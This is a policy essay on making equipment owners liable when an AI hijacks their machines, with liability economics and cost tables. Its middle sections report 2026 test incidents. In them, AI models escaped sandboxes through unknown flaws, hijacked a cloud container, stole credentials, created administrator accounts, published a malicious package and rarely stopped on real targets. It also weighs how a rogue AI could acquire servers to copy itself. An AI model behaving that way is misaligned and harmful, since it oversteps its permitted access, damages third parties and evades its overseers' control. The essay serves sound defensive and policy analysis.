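# Making owners liable for hijacked equipment as a way to secure infrastructure against AI

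## What the proposal says and what it leaves open

Under a proposed legal rule, people who own or run computers, laboratory machines or other equipment would have to pay for the harm if an AI took over that equipment and used it to cause a catastrophe. They would be liable even if they had not built the AI or asked it to do anything. The threat of paying would give them a reason to secure the equipment beforehand. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed the rule in three sentences of his January 2025 essay *d/acc*.

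Equipment here counts as hijacked when a person or an AI other than its owner or operator controls it without permission. The owner holds the equipment and the operator runs it day to day. They are often the same person.

### How a device gets hijacked

Hijacking a device can be very simple. Many cheap internet-connected devices leave the factory with a default password such as "123456". Anyone who finds such a device online and guesses the password can log in, install a program and control it. A group of hijacked devices controlled together is called a botnet. Botnets are often used for denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of devices flood a website or other service with traffic until it stops working for its real users.

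The best-known case is Mirai, a botnet that appeared in August 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reconstructs how it spread. An infected device probed random internet addresses for machines that accepted logins over Telnet, an old protocol for controlling a computer remotely. When one answered, the malware tried ten username-and-password pairs chosen at random from a list of 62. If a pair worked, the malware reported the address and password to a server, and a separate program logged in, identified the type of system and installed a matching copy of Mirai. The new copy deleted its own file, disguised its name, shut down rival malware and scanned for more devices while it waited for commands. A restart cleared the infection, but a device that kept the same password could be infected again.

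Mirai infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and about 64,500 within 20 hours. It held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices that September and peaked at 600,000 in late November, after a new variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers. Its attack on the website Krebs on Security exceeded 600 gigabits per second. The hosting company OVH reported an attack of more than a terabit per second, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. Mirai also attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find other firms' websites.

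Mirai mostly hijacked security cameras, video recorders and home routers, which Antonakakis and colleagues count among the least powerful machines on the internet. They also describe the hijackers' methods as those of novices. The hijackers in 2016 were people, but ten years later an OpenAI agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Schneier, 2026). Mirai matters most to the liability argument because the losses fell on the websites under attack. The owners of the hijacked devices mostly didn't bear those losses, so they had little reason to change a password.

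### What liability does before anyone is hurt

The prospect of a lawsuit can change what people do before any harm occurs. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants AI developers to face more liability, used driving to explain this on AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). A driver who would have to pay for a crash has a reason not to text at the wheel, speed too much, or make an unnecessary trip. Weil grants that existing law may not produce exactly the right amount of caution. Applied to routers, the idea is that an owner who expects to pay for a hijacker's damage will harden the device by changing the password and installing updates, or replace it if it no longer gets any. For this to happen, the owner must have heard of the rule, know what to do about it, and believe that somebody could trace the damage back to one router.

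How strong the pressure is depends on the kind of liability. Under negligence, a victim has to show that the owner owed them reasonable care and failed to take it, and that the failure caused the harm. An owner who had changed the password and kept the software current would probably owe nothing, even if an intruder got in through a flaw that nobody knew about. Under strict liability the same owner would have to pay, careful or not. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite and a neighbour who keeps a pet tiger. American law puts dynamite among "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that can create large risks for others even when the people doing them are careful. (A home router is about as common as a kettle, so it fits that category badly.)

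A negligence rule gives owners who have taken reasonable care no reason to do more. Strict liability makes them pay for any harm that still occurs, so they have a reason to ask whether the device needs to be online at all. But it can also make people pay for harm they had no practical way to prevent. Negligence has an administrative cost, because someone has to decide what reasonable care means for a person who bought a camera and plugged it in.

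### Buterin's three sentences

The essay is an update on d/acc, Buterin's programme of speeding up defensive technology while keeping power decentralized. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, among other words, and "acc" for acceleration. Typical projects include air filtering, early detection of pandemics and more secure software. Buterin reasons that people don't need a powerful protector where defence is easy, and he considers powerful protectors dangerous in themselves. He first set out the programme in 2023. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) responded that Buterin had said the profit motive would not steer technology the right way by itself, but had not said how markets should change. Nielsen offered the price of carbon as a comparison. Owner liability can be read as a later answer to Nielsen, since it would put a price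 on insecurity.

Buterin presents the proposal as part of his answer to the AI safety community, whose criticism of his 2023 essay he found the most compelling. These critics granted that society could build all the defences the essay called for if it had half a century to prepare. But they argued that AI as capable as people might be three years away, and superintelligence three years after that, so regulation was also needed to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin conceded that he had offered little on this beyond "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He then asked what regulation he would support if the critics were right about the timing.

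He had two worries about the usual kind of AI regulation. The first was that rules become outdated. California's SB-1047 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 reached the state of the art for about $6 million. The second was that governments exempt their own militaries, which he thinks are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Liability avoids the first problem because it applies to the damage, however the model was built.

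Buterin notes that most discussion of AI liability has considered holding users, deployers (firms that offer an AI as a service) or developers liable. He prefers user liability in principle, since the user decides what the AI does. He also thinks liability close to the point of use gives companies less reason to close their source code or surveil their customers. But some users are poor or anonymous and could never pay for a catastrophe. Deployers and developers usually have more money and a lot of influence over how safe a model is, so he accepts holding them liable as well.

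Buterin then suggests putting liability on other parties who are more certain to have resources, an approach he calls "under-explored". He proposes holding liable the "owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over", for instance by hacking, in the course of some catastrophically harmful action. He expects this to create a very broad incentive to secure the world's infrastructure, especially computing and biological infrastructure.

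Buterin's rule is broader than his reason for it. He looks beyond users because he wants defendants with money, but "any equipment" includes the hijacked camera of a family no richer than the average chatbot user. The argument works much better for a cloud company or a large laboratory than for the sort of device that made up Mirai. He also gives no evidence that owners respond to this kind of threat. The closest precedent in the essay is Taiwan's experiment with liability for false advertising, which he mentions as a way to encourage defences against misinformation. Nor does he apply to owner liability the test he applied to users. Owners who must pay for every hijack may well prefer sealed equipment that only its manufacturer can alter, which would fit poorly with a programme for spreading power.

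Buterin states some of the limits himself. Liability does nothing about militaries and other "above-the-law" actors. He calls it a temporary stopgap, and says the same of his second, more forceful strategy. That strategy is a capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. He reasons that whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, so both measures only give people time to build better defences. This seems a stronger objection to the computing cut than to owner liability. Chip controls become less effective once dangerous AI runs on laptops, but a well-hardened machine doesn't become easier to break into because the same AI runs on cheaper hardware. Buterin also cautions against putting liability everywhere, because small innovators benefit from working without fear of lawsuits.

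### What has happened to the idea since

Buterin has continued to write about secure infrastructure, but he does not seem to have developed the liability proposal. The clearest evidence is his July 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and, in one ending, kills nearly everyone. The scenario's lead author reposted the reply with his own comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). The policies Buterin favours in it include a treaty on the most advanced hardware, more transparency at AI companies, and protecting potential targets ("armor the sheep") in preference to hunting down every attacker. He does not list owner liability, although it would be an obvious way to get owners to protect their equipment.

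Kokotajlo's objection to that item matters here too. He points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everybody body armour would not be feasible, and he would choose between protecting targets and catching attackers case by case. Whether routers and laboratories are more like the murder case depends largely on how much it costs to harden them. Buterin expects that cost to fall. In the same reply, he argues that software developers will eventually use AI to find their own bugs before release. Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* reports a later post in which he backs AI-assisted formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification. If he is right, much of the hardening will happen before the owner buys the device.

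The other half of the 2025 package has received more attention since. Basu (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, reported that when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres, Buterin answered that the ability to cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent would be better. Other advocates of AI liability have mostly focused on the AI companies. Weil wants developers to pay. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would make a company that deploys an AI liable for the AI's actions as if they were the company's own, on the ground that full responsibility works best when it rests on the one party most able to prevent the harm. Nobody appears to have turned Buterin's three sentences into a draft rule.

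### The decisions he left to others

A hypothetical case shows how much such a draft would have to settle. One million routers of a single model are in use. Over a year, an intruder hijacks 20,000 of them, then uses them all at once to attack a hospital's online service. The attack takes the service offline, though 10,000 routers would have been enough, and the hospital loses £2 million.

Buterin does not say whether owners would pay only if they had been careless. Under strict liability, all 20,000 would be liable. Under negligence, a court would have to separate the owners who ignored a warning from those who followed the manual fully. The court would also face a causation problem, because no single owner could have saved the hospital. If one owner had secured a router, the other 19,999 routers would still have joined the attack. The service would have kept running only if at least 10,001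 owners had secured theirs.

The phrase "owners or operators" leaves open which of the two should pay when they are different people. For example, an internet provider may own a household's router and update it remotely, while the household merely keeps it on a shelf. Evidence from Mirai suggests that the choice matters a good deal. Antonakakis and colleagues found that infections on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5 percent between September 2016 and February 2017, and they took falls of this kind as a sign that some network operators had stepped in. They also considered Deutsche Telekom's patching of its customers' routers the best explanation for the decline after the November peak, and their explanation does not involve hundreds of thousands of households changing their passwords.

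A £2 million loss is serious for a hospital but hardly a catastrophe in Buterin's sense, so on a literal reading of the proposal the router owners would owe nothing. A rule confined to catastrophes would impose no liability for any smaller attack, then make households liable for far more than they could pay. It is also unclear whether owners should be liable if the intruder turned out to be a person rather than an AI. Owners cannot know in advance which will try the password, and the precautions are largely the same for both.

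Buterin names no exemptions, though his worry about small innovators suggests he might accept some. Households, small firms, charities and public bodies would all have grounds to ask for one, and the hospital may itself own hijacked machines.

He sets no limit on damages either. If the hospital could collect the whole loss from any one defendant, a single family might owe £2 million. If the court divided the loss equally, each owner of a hijacked router would owe £100. Since the intruder hijacks one router in fifty, the expected cost to each of the million owners would be £2 a year, and an owner who thought only about the money would spend no more than that on security.

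## What an AI gains from other people's machines

In the hospital example, each hijacked router only sends traffic. An AI could want other people's equipment for different purposes, and the case for owner liability is stronger for some purposes than for others. The harm at issue is damage that an AI does to a third party through equipment it controls without permission. Owners already have a reason to stop intruders from copying their files, even if many don't act on it, so liability adds a new reason only where the damage falls on somebody else.

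### Computing power, addresses, credentials and physical effects

An AI would need computing power to run copies of itself, and few machines have enough. A model made up of 500 billion one-byte numbers, for example, occupies 500 gigabytes. A server with eight AI chips of 80 gigabytes each could hold it in memory. Holding it on home routers with a quarter of a gigabyte each would take 2,000 of them, and over household connections they would be uselessly slow even if somebody got them to work together. The machines that could run such a model are mostly in data centres, universities and company server rooms, though gaming computers can run smaller models.

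Almost any connected device can supply a network address. Traffic relayed through a hijacked camera appears to come from the camera, which hides the real source and gets around blocks on known bad addresses. Human criminals want this as much as an AI would. Google's threat researchers investigated a case in which attackers broke into an organization's cloud environment and built a team of AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) from a coding chatbot and some written instructions. The agents switched internet addresses without a human operator and compromised thousands of credentials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

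Credentials are passwords, access tokens and digital keys. Servers, developers' laptops and cloud accounts tend to hold a lot of them, and one stolen credential can give an attacker access to several other systems without the need to find another flaw. People also publish credentials by accident, and Buterin's wording doesn't clearly cover that case. If a firm leaves a password on a public web page and an AI uses it to log in to the firm's account on somebody else's server, it isn't obvious that the AI has taken over any of the firm's equipment.

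Physical effects come from equipment that moves or makes things, such as vehicles, industrial controllers and laboratory machines. A single device may be enough to cause a disaster, so the number of hijacked machines matters much less here. The break-ins of 2026 involved servers, accounts and data.

### The break-ins of 2026

The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got it through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages. They then went looking for the test's answers at Hugging Face.

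The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face hijacked somebody else's equipment on the way. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without requiring a login. An agent took full control of the customer's container, a compartment that keeps one customer's programs separate from those of others. The agents then used it to relay traffic, run code and pass on results. The summary of Hugging Face's timeline in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes this machine as the base for the entire campaign.

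An AI took over one party's equipment and used it against another, which is very close to the case Buterin had in mind, though the result was far from a catastrophe. Under his rule, the Modal customer would be a defendant and Hugging Face the claimant. Modal's own liability is less clear, because it supplied the underlying machines but confirmed that its platform had not been breached. A login requirement would probably have kept the agents out of the customer's application. It is harder to say whether it would have protected Hugging Face, because the agents had other places to work from. In an update to its first public report, OpenAI (2026) said its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services. They used one as a relay and another for storage.

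Hugging Face's own weaknesses were harder to fix. The agents found 14 of its users' credentials in a public dataset, then uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's processing software disclose secrets and run their commands. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single machine to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Changing passwords and installing updates would not have closed a flaw that nobody knew about, but Hugging Face might have been able to limit what happened afterwards. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends the old remedies of giving each credential as few powers as possible, making credentials expire quickly, and watching for automated accounts that behave oddly.

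After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found much more ordinary weaknesses. The incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) all happened in exercises built by the testing firm Irregular. Claude, Anthropic's model, was instructed to retrieve a secret from a fictional company and told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open.

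In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, an internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others, and got into one company's application through a well-known type of database flaw and a debugging page that displayed credentials. Anthropic says that Claude relied on basic weaknesses like poor passwords and services with no login, and found no complex flaws in any of the three incidents. Ordinary hardening would very likely have stopped both of these break-ins. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

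The third organization was a security company, an unusual example of carelessness. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library where most Python programmers get code to install. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concludes that all fifteen probably belonged to security vendors, which install new packages on purpose to check them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. The vendor could have prevented this by keeping useful credentials off a machine used to run suspicious code. The report also describes a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems when it had no way to abandon its task. The report's summary of this incident gives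 too little detail to judge what the owners had done wrong.

Google's three cases, all in May, were simpler. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini got into one company by guessing passwords, and into two other protected systems with credentials it found in a public repository. Strong passwords and a second login step would have protected against the guessing. The owners of the leaked credentials needed to cancel them. Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service, but did not specify the flaw (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, The Star, 2026). Irregular, which also ran that test, said no "sophisticated cyber action" was involved. That suggests an ordinary weakness, but it is thin evidence from a firm with an interest in the answer.

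All of these models had been instructed to break into something and were running without the safeguards that companies put on released products. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an AI would target equipment for its own purposes. They are better evidence about the owners, who in most of the cases with a published cause had left a security weakness that a competent administrator would have fixed. They also show that owners can't rely on an intruding AI to stop. Google's model and Anthropic's research model both stopped after identifying their targets as real companies. But when Anthropic replayed its research model's run from the point where the model identified a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the replays.

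### Acquiring servers and copying itself

An AI that wanted to survive a shutdown by its developer would need a copy of its weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up a model. It would also need servers able to run that file, and a way to keep them running without the owner objecting. We can learn a good deal from the incidents about getting control of servers, but much less about the other requirements.

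Besides the machines at Hugging Face, the agents quickly took over parts of OpenAI's own research cloud, where staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used them to regain administrator access. Nothing had to keep running in between. Cleaning a hijacked machine therefore takes more than a restart, which was enough to remove Mirai. The owner also has to replace every credential the intruder may have seen.

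Mythos 5 had more difficulty getting money. PyPI required an email address, and the email services the model tried required a phone number. To pay for a phone number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and to find cryptocurrency. These attempts failed, and it eventually found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. The model was seeking resources to finish a task it had been set, but the example is small because a phone number costs much less than a server.

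None of the three incidents in Anthropic's July account involved Claude copying itself elsewhere, and OpenAI attributes its agents' behaviour to their attempts to solve the test. An AI built on a closed model would have to steal the weights before it could copy itself, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Hugging Face ran one such model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers to analyse the attack. The constraint on an open-weight AI would therefore be servers, which is the best argument for a rule aimed at computing power.

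The behaviour may become less common as training improves. In Anthropic's simulated version of these exercises, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world. Even a 30 percent rate would expose owners to a lot of risk if many agents were at work.

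### How many machines would have to be hardened

Owner liability would deny a rogue AI anywhere to run only if it led owners to harden nearly all vulnerable machines, unless the AI needed a large share of them. If the AI needs N machines and V are vulnerable at the start, fewer than N must remain vulnerable after hardening, so the hardened share must exceed 1 − N/V.

If an AI needed 50,000 ordinary servers and 5 million were vulnerable, owners would have to harden more than 99 percent of them to leave it with too few. If it needed 1,000 AI-grade servers and 10,000 were exposed, the threshold would fall to 90 percent. If it needed only one relay to hide behind, owners would have to harden every device, which no legal rule will achieve.

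These figures are invented, but the comparison probably holds for real ones. AI-grade servers are scarce and expensive, and 10,000 of them might belong to a few hundred organizations with technical staff and lawyers. A regulator could write to each organization, and getting more than 90 percent of them to act is ambitious but conceivable. The threat of lawsuits could not plausibly get more than 99 percent of the owners of 5 million assorted servers to act.

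Foreign owners make both thresholds harder to meet. Suppose the law reaches the owners of 6,000 of the 10,000 exposed AI-grade servers and all of them comply. The AI still has 4,000 available, four times what it needs. One country's rule could deny it the servers only if fewer than 1,000 lay beyond the law's reach, or if owners abroad hardened theirs for other reasons. A court might hold a foreign owner liable for damage in the court's own country, but an owner who doubts that anybody could collect has little reason to harden a server because of it.

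An AI with money, or with a person willing to help, can also rent servers from a cloud company in the normal way. Renting involves no hijacking, so Buterin's clause on equipment doesn't apply. But 1,000 AI-grade servers at $20 an hour each would cost $480,000 a day, and the provider can check who is paying and cut the customer off. Hardening might therefore push an AI towards a market where somebody can at least ask questions. An AI that uses a stolen customer account avoids the bill and falls between renting and hijacking, because the provider's machines work as intended but the customer has lost control of them.

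### When flaws appear faster than owners can fix them

A hardened machine may not stay hardened, although the calculation so far assumes that it does. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw in the package software Artifactory. OpenAI blocked the route on July 5 and 6, reported the flaw to the developer, and resumed its security tests on July 7. Within two days, agents had reached the internet through a separate unknown flaw in the same product. By July 13 they had exploited another flaw. OpenAI is one of the best-resourced technology companies in the world and had staff investigating the software at the time, so a dental practice running its own server would have had little chance of keeping the agents out.

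Owners can do something about attacks that use known flaws, because the warning is public. On July 19, agents noticed that a machine was running a version of the Linux operating system with a recently published flaw. They downloaded the published code for exploiting it, adapted it and gained control of the machine. Liability could encourage owners to install fixes sooner. It can't make them fix a flaw that only the attacker knows about, although they can still take a machine offline or limit what an intruder could reach from it.

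The number of exposed servers depends heavily on how quickly owners act. If a newly published flaw exposes all 5 million ordinary servers and owners fix half of the remaining ones each month, it takes over six and a half months for the number to fall below 50,000. If another flaw exposes all of them every three months, the number never falls below 625,000. If operators of the 10,000 AI-grade servers fixed half of the remaining ones each week, the number exposed would fall below 1,000 in a little over three weeks. A rule under which regulators only checked whether a machine had ever been secured would miss most of the effect of that speed.

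AI helps defenders too. OpenAI has used its own models to search its critical systems for flaws. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI tools helped Hugging Face detect an attack, and that AI analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models for the analysis, but their safeguards blocked real attack commands. These advantages go to organizations with security teams. Households will mostly benefit indirectly, when a maker uses AI to find a flaw and sends out an update.

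### What partial hardening still achieves

Hardening still helps if it falls short of 99 percent, because it can slow an intruder down considerably. Suppose a program spreads by probing addresses at random, and the number of machines it controls doubles every hour when 5 million are vulnerable. Starting from one machine, it reaches 50,000 in about 16 hours. If owners have hardened 90 percent, each probe is a tenth as likely to find a victim, so doubling takes ten hours and the same spread takes about six and a half days. The AI still gets its 50,000 machines if nobody intervenes, but defenders have most of a week to act.

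Whether a week is enough time to detect the AI depends on who is monitoring for it. Hugging Face detected its intruder within days. OpenAI's agents reached the public internet on July 8, and the company did not connect them to the break-in until July 20. A capable AI might also work from a list of exposed machines instead of probing at random, in which case hardening would slow it much less than this calculation suggests.

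Obstacles also make an intruder work harder. Within its first 70 actions, Mythos 5 decided to publish its package, but it succeeded only around action 1,400, after spending most of the session getting past PyPI's registration requirements. PyPI then removed the package within about an hour. A human vandal would probably have given up long before the model succeeded, so an obstacle that deters people may only delay an AI that can easily keep trying. Still, each extra attempt gives someone another chance to notice. One of the GPT-5.6 agents at Hugging Face obtained a machine's credentials and tried to use them to see more of the system, but failed because they carried few permissions. Refusals like these leave records, which help only if someone reads them, and the two organizations that Anthropic reached evidently had not.

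Securing only some machines helps least against an AI trying to hide its traffic, because the AI needs only one neglected camera. It helps far more against attacks that need many machines, like the one on the hospital.

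## Choosing who should pay

Five parties could have done something about the attack on the hospital: the intruder, the owners of the 20,000 hijacked routers, the internet providers that connect them, the maker of the routers, and the hospital. Buterin would make the owners liable. Whether that is a good choice depends on what each party could have done and how much it would have cost.

### The least-cost avoider and the Hand formula

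Lawyers who use economics usually want the least-cost avoider to pay, meaning the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The idea comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, the judge Richard Posner (2005) recalls that Calabresi took it as axiomatic that the main purpose of accident law is to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. On that view, spending £100 to prevent £50 of expected harm is wasteful.

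When nobody is sure who the cheapest avoider is, *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) recommends putting the cost on the party that can most easily bargain with the others to correct a wrong choice. For routers, this is probably the internet provider. It already has a contract with every customer and often buys the routers it supplies, so it could charge careless customers more or stop buying from a careless maker. A household can't renegotiate with a router manufacturer. Calabresi and Melamed add that a society may also care about who ends up poorer, so the cheapest rule is not automatically the right one.

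The least-cost avoider test is for choosing between parties. To decide whether one particular party was careless, American lawyers often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A row of barges had broken loose from a New York pier, and one drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat. But the barge's attendant had left the previous evening, so nobody noticed the leak, and it sank with its cargo of flour.

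Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if it skips a precaution for which B < PL. If there is a 1 percent chance of £5,000 of harm, the owner should pay for a £20 precaution that removes the risk but need not buy an £80 one. A precaution that only halves the risk is worth £25. Hand decided that the barge's owner should bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug bore the rest, because their men had failed to secure the barges properly.

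### Why owners do so little

An insecure router creates an externality, a cost that falls on somebody other than the person making the decision. Each hijacked router accounts for £100 of the hospital's loss, while its owner may notice nothing worse than a slow connection. In *Liability for Botnet Attacks*, the legal scholar Jennifer Chandler (2006) considers this externality the key problem with botnets. People who write botnet software try not to disturb the infected computer, because an owner who notices trouble may remove the infection. An owner who spends money on security is still exposed to attacks from everyone else's machines.

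Prices in the criminal market suggest how large the gap is. Chandler reports that hijacked computers were offered for 5 to 10 cents each, and that a businessman paid $1,000 for attacks on his competitors in 2003 that cost the victims more than $2 million.

This is a good argument for taking the loss off the hospital, but not necessarily for putting it on the owners. Providers and makers also escape most of the cost. A provider that spends more on security makes the whole internet a little safer but, as Chandler notes, may lose customers to cheaper competitors.

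### The case for and against each party

The intruder is the obvious party to hold liable, but is usually the hardest to collect from. In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner (2004) point out that people who spread malicious code can hide their tracks and rarely have enough money to pay for the damage. An AI normally owns nothing that a court could seize, but its developer may be rich. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the agents' developer, OpenAI, was easy to identify and well able to pay, so there would have been little reason to pursue the Modal customer whose container the agents had hijacked. Owner liability is more useful when the AI is an open-weight model and nobody knows who started it.

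The hospital could have bought a service that filters out floods of traffic. Such services cost about $12,000 a month when Chandler wrote, and she doubted that a court would call a victim careless for going without one. Because the intruder chooses the target, a hospital can't know in advance whether it will be attacked. If it knew it would lose £2 million, protection at £150,000 a year would be worth buying. But if 14 hospitals were equally likely to be attacked, protecting them all would cost £2.1 million a year, more than the expected loss.

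The economist Hal Varian (2000), in *Managing Online Security Risks*, preferred to make network operators liable, because most users don't know how to stop an attacker from taking over their computers. He compared the problem to cash-machine fraud. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong, whereas British customers had to prove the bank wrong. British banks therefore had little reason to take care, and Varian blamed this for fraud at their machines. He agreed that customers should keep some of the risk, since those who bear none of the losses may become careless. The analogy is imperfect because a bank runs its cash machines, while a network operator may control only the line to a router that the household bought in a shop.

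Lichtman and Posner make the fullest case for provider liability. A provider can notice when a home connection suddenly starts sending traffic all day, then phone the customer or cut the connection. Owners are easy to find, and most could pay their small share of the damage, but few hospitals would sue 20,000 households for £100 each, because the lawsuits would cost more than they brought in.

The main objection is that providers would overreact by dropping everybody who looked risky, since they earn little from any one subscriber. That might include people whose presence online benefits others. Lichtman and Posner reply that viruses also drive people offline, and less selectively. They argue that if society wants more people online, it should subsidize access rather than excuse providers from liability. A restaurant still has to pass health inspections even if it brings customers to a struggling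 neighbourhood. Their argument is a reasonable answer to higher prices, but it does much less for a family that needs to call an ambulance after a provider has cut off its connection by mistake.

Chandler also considers making providers pay, but with more doubt. She rejects relying on lawsuits against users because they would be expensive and many infected computers are abroad. Even careful users get infected when an attack arrives before the fix. However, she worries that providers able to control traffic for security would also control it for other purposes, and mentions a Canadian provider that blocked its subscribers from a union's website during a labour dispute. She also expects small providers to struggle with the cost. She partly answers some of these objections. For example, when providers blocked a channel that spammers used for email, new services appeared for customers with a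 legitimate need to run their own mail servers. But she admits that many of the objections are difficult to answer.

In earlier work, Chandler had proposed that victims sue the company that sold unreasonably insecure software. She acknowledges the main objection, that people also infect their computers by opening attachments and downloading files, so better software would solve only part of the problem. This matters less for routers and cameras, because people don't open email attachments on them and Mirai got in with default passwords that makers had chosen. The case for holding makers liable is therefore stronger for these devices than for the home computers Chandler had in mind.

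Flaws that attackers find before the maker does are a more serious problem. August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, modelled several policies and found that making the software company pay for losses does little good when attacks on unknown flaws are common. Making the company bear part of users' patching costs works better, provided that installing patches isn't too expensive. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that unknown flaws deserve more weight now than they did in 2011. A maker that sends updates automatically has already taken over most of the patching cost, since the owner only has to leave the router plugged in.

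### The cost of protecting a million routers

The hospital's loss of £2 million a year comes to £2 for each of the million routers in use. Suppose the maker can keep the routers patched for £200,000 a year, or £0.20 per router. Providers can quarantine an infected router, cutting it off until somebody has cleaned it, for £15. With 20,000 infected routers a year, this costs £300,000, or £0.30 for each router in use. Replacing a £60 router every five years costs its owner £12 a year.

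If each measure prevented the whole loss, the maker's patch and the providers' quarantine would both pass the Hand formula. Replacement would fail, because owners would spend £12 to prevent £2 of harm. If each measure prevented only half the loss at the same cost, the benefit would fall to £1, but the results would stay the same.

If there is also a 1 percent yearly chance that an AI uses these routers to cause a £20 billion catastrophe, the expected loss rises by £200 million a year, or £200 per router. With the hospital's £2, the total is £202, so a measure that prevents half of this loss is worth £101. The table shows each measure's yearly benefit per router, minus its cost.

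| Measure | Cost | Prevents all of a £2 loss | Prevents half of a £2 loss | Prevents half of a £202 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's patch | £0.20 | £1.80 | £0.80 | £100.80 |
| Provider's quarantine | £0.30 | £1.70 | £0.70 | £100.70 |
| Owner's replacement | £12.00 | −£10.00 | −£11.00 | £89.00 |

Every measure now passes, including replacement. The maker is still the least-cost avoider until it stops supporting the product. After that, quarantine is the cheapest measure left, but only replacement, of the three, removes the flaw.

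### Which assumptions matter

The result for owners depends heavily on how likely and how costly the catastrophe is. Spending £12 per router on a measure that halves the risk is justified only if the expected loss is at least £24 per router. For a £20 billion catastrophe, that requires a yearly chance of about 0.11 percent. Nobody can estimate such a chance well enough to tell 0.11 percent from 0.01 percent, and a court would have to make that distinction after the event. The calculation also assumes that the AI couldn't switch to another model of router.

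Replacing a router is also an expensive precaution. A household that would have bought a new one after ten years anyway pays only £6 a year extra to replace it after five, but that is still more than a £2 loss. Changing a default password might take ten minutes. If that time is worth £3, the change costs £0.60 a year over five years and is easily worth making against an attack like Mirai. The maker could have given each router a different password for even less, but owners can still take some precautions that are worth the money.

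Replacing only the infected routers would also be cheaper, at £1.2 million a year, or £1.20 for each router in use. That is a tenth of the cost of replacing all routers on a schedule. Owners can't easily tell which routers are infected, but providers often can. Providers can therefore use quarantine to make the owners of infected routers act, or as a substitute when those owners don't.

The ranking of makers and providers is less certain. The patch costs £200,000 however many households use the router, so once fewer than about 670,000 routers remain in use, patching costs more per router than quarantine. Below 200,000 routers, a patch that prevents half of a £2 loss per router costs more than it saves, which helps explain why makers stop supporting old products. Quarantine costs more as infections spread, and would cost £1.50 for every router in use if one in ten were infected.

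The half-effective case also assumes that preventing half the hijackings prevents half the loss. Halving the hijackings would not have saved the hospital, since the intruder had twice as many routers as the attack needed. The assumption makes sense only as an average over many attacks of different sizes, some of which would fail for lack of routers.

### Making several parties pay

If the patch halves the £2 loss, £1 remains. If quarantine then halves that, it saves another £0.50 and costs £0.30, so it is worth having both. Replacing the equipment as well would save only another £0.25 and cost £12, so it is not worth doing. A rule that charged only the least-cost avoider would lead to the patch being installed, but not to the quarantine.

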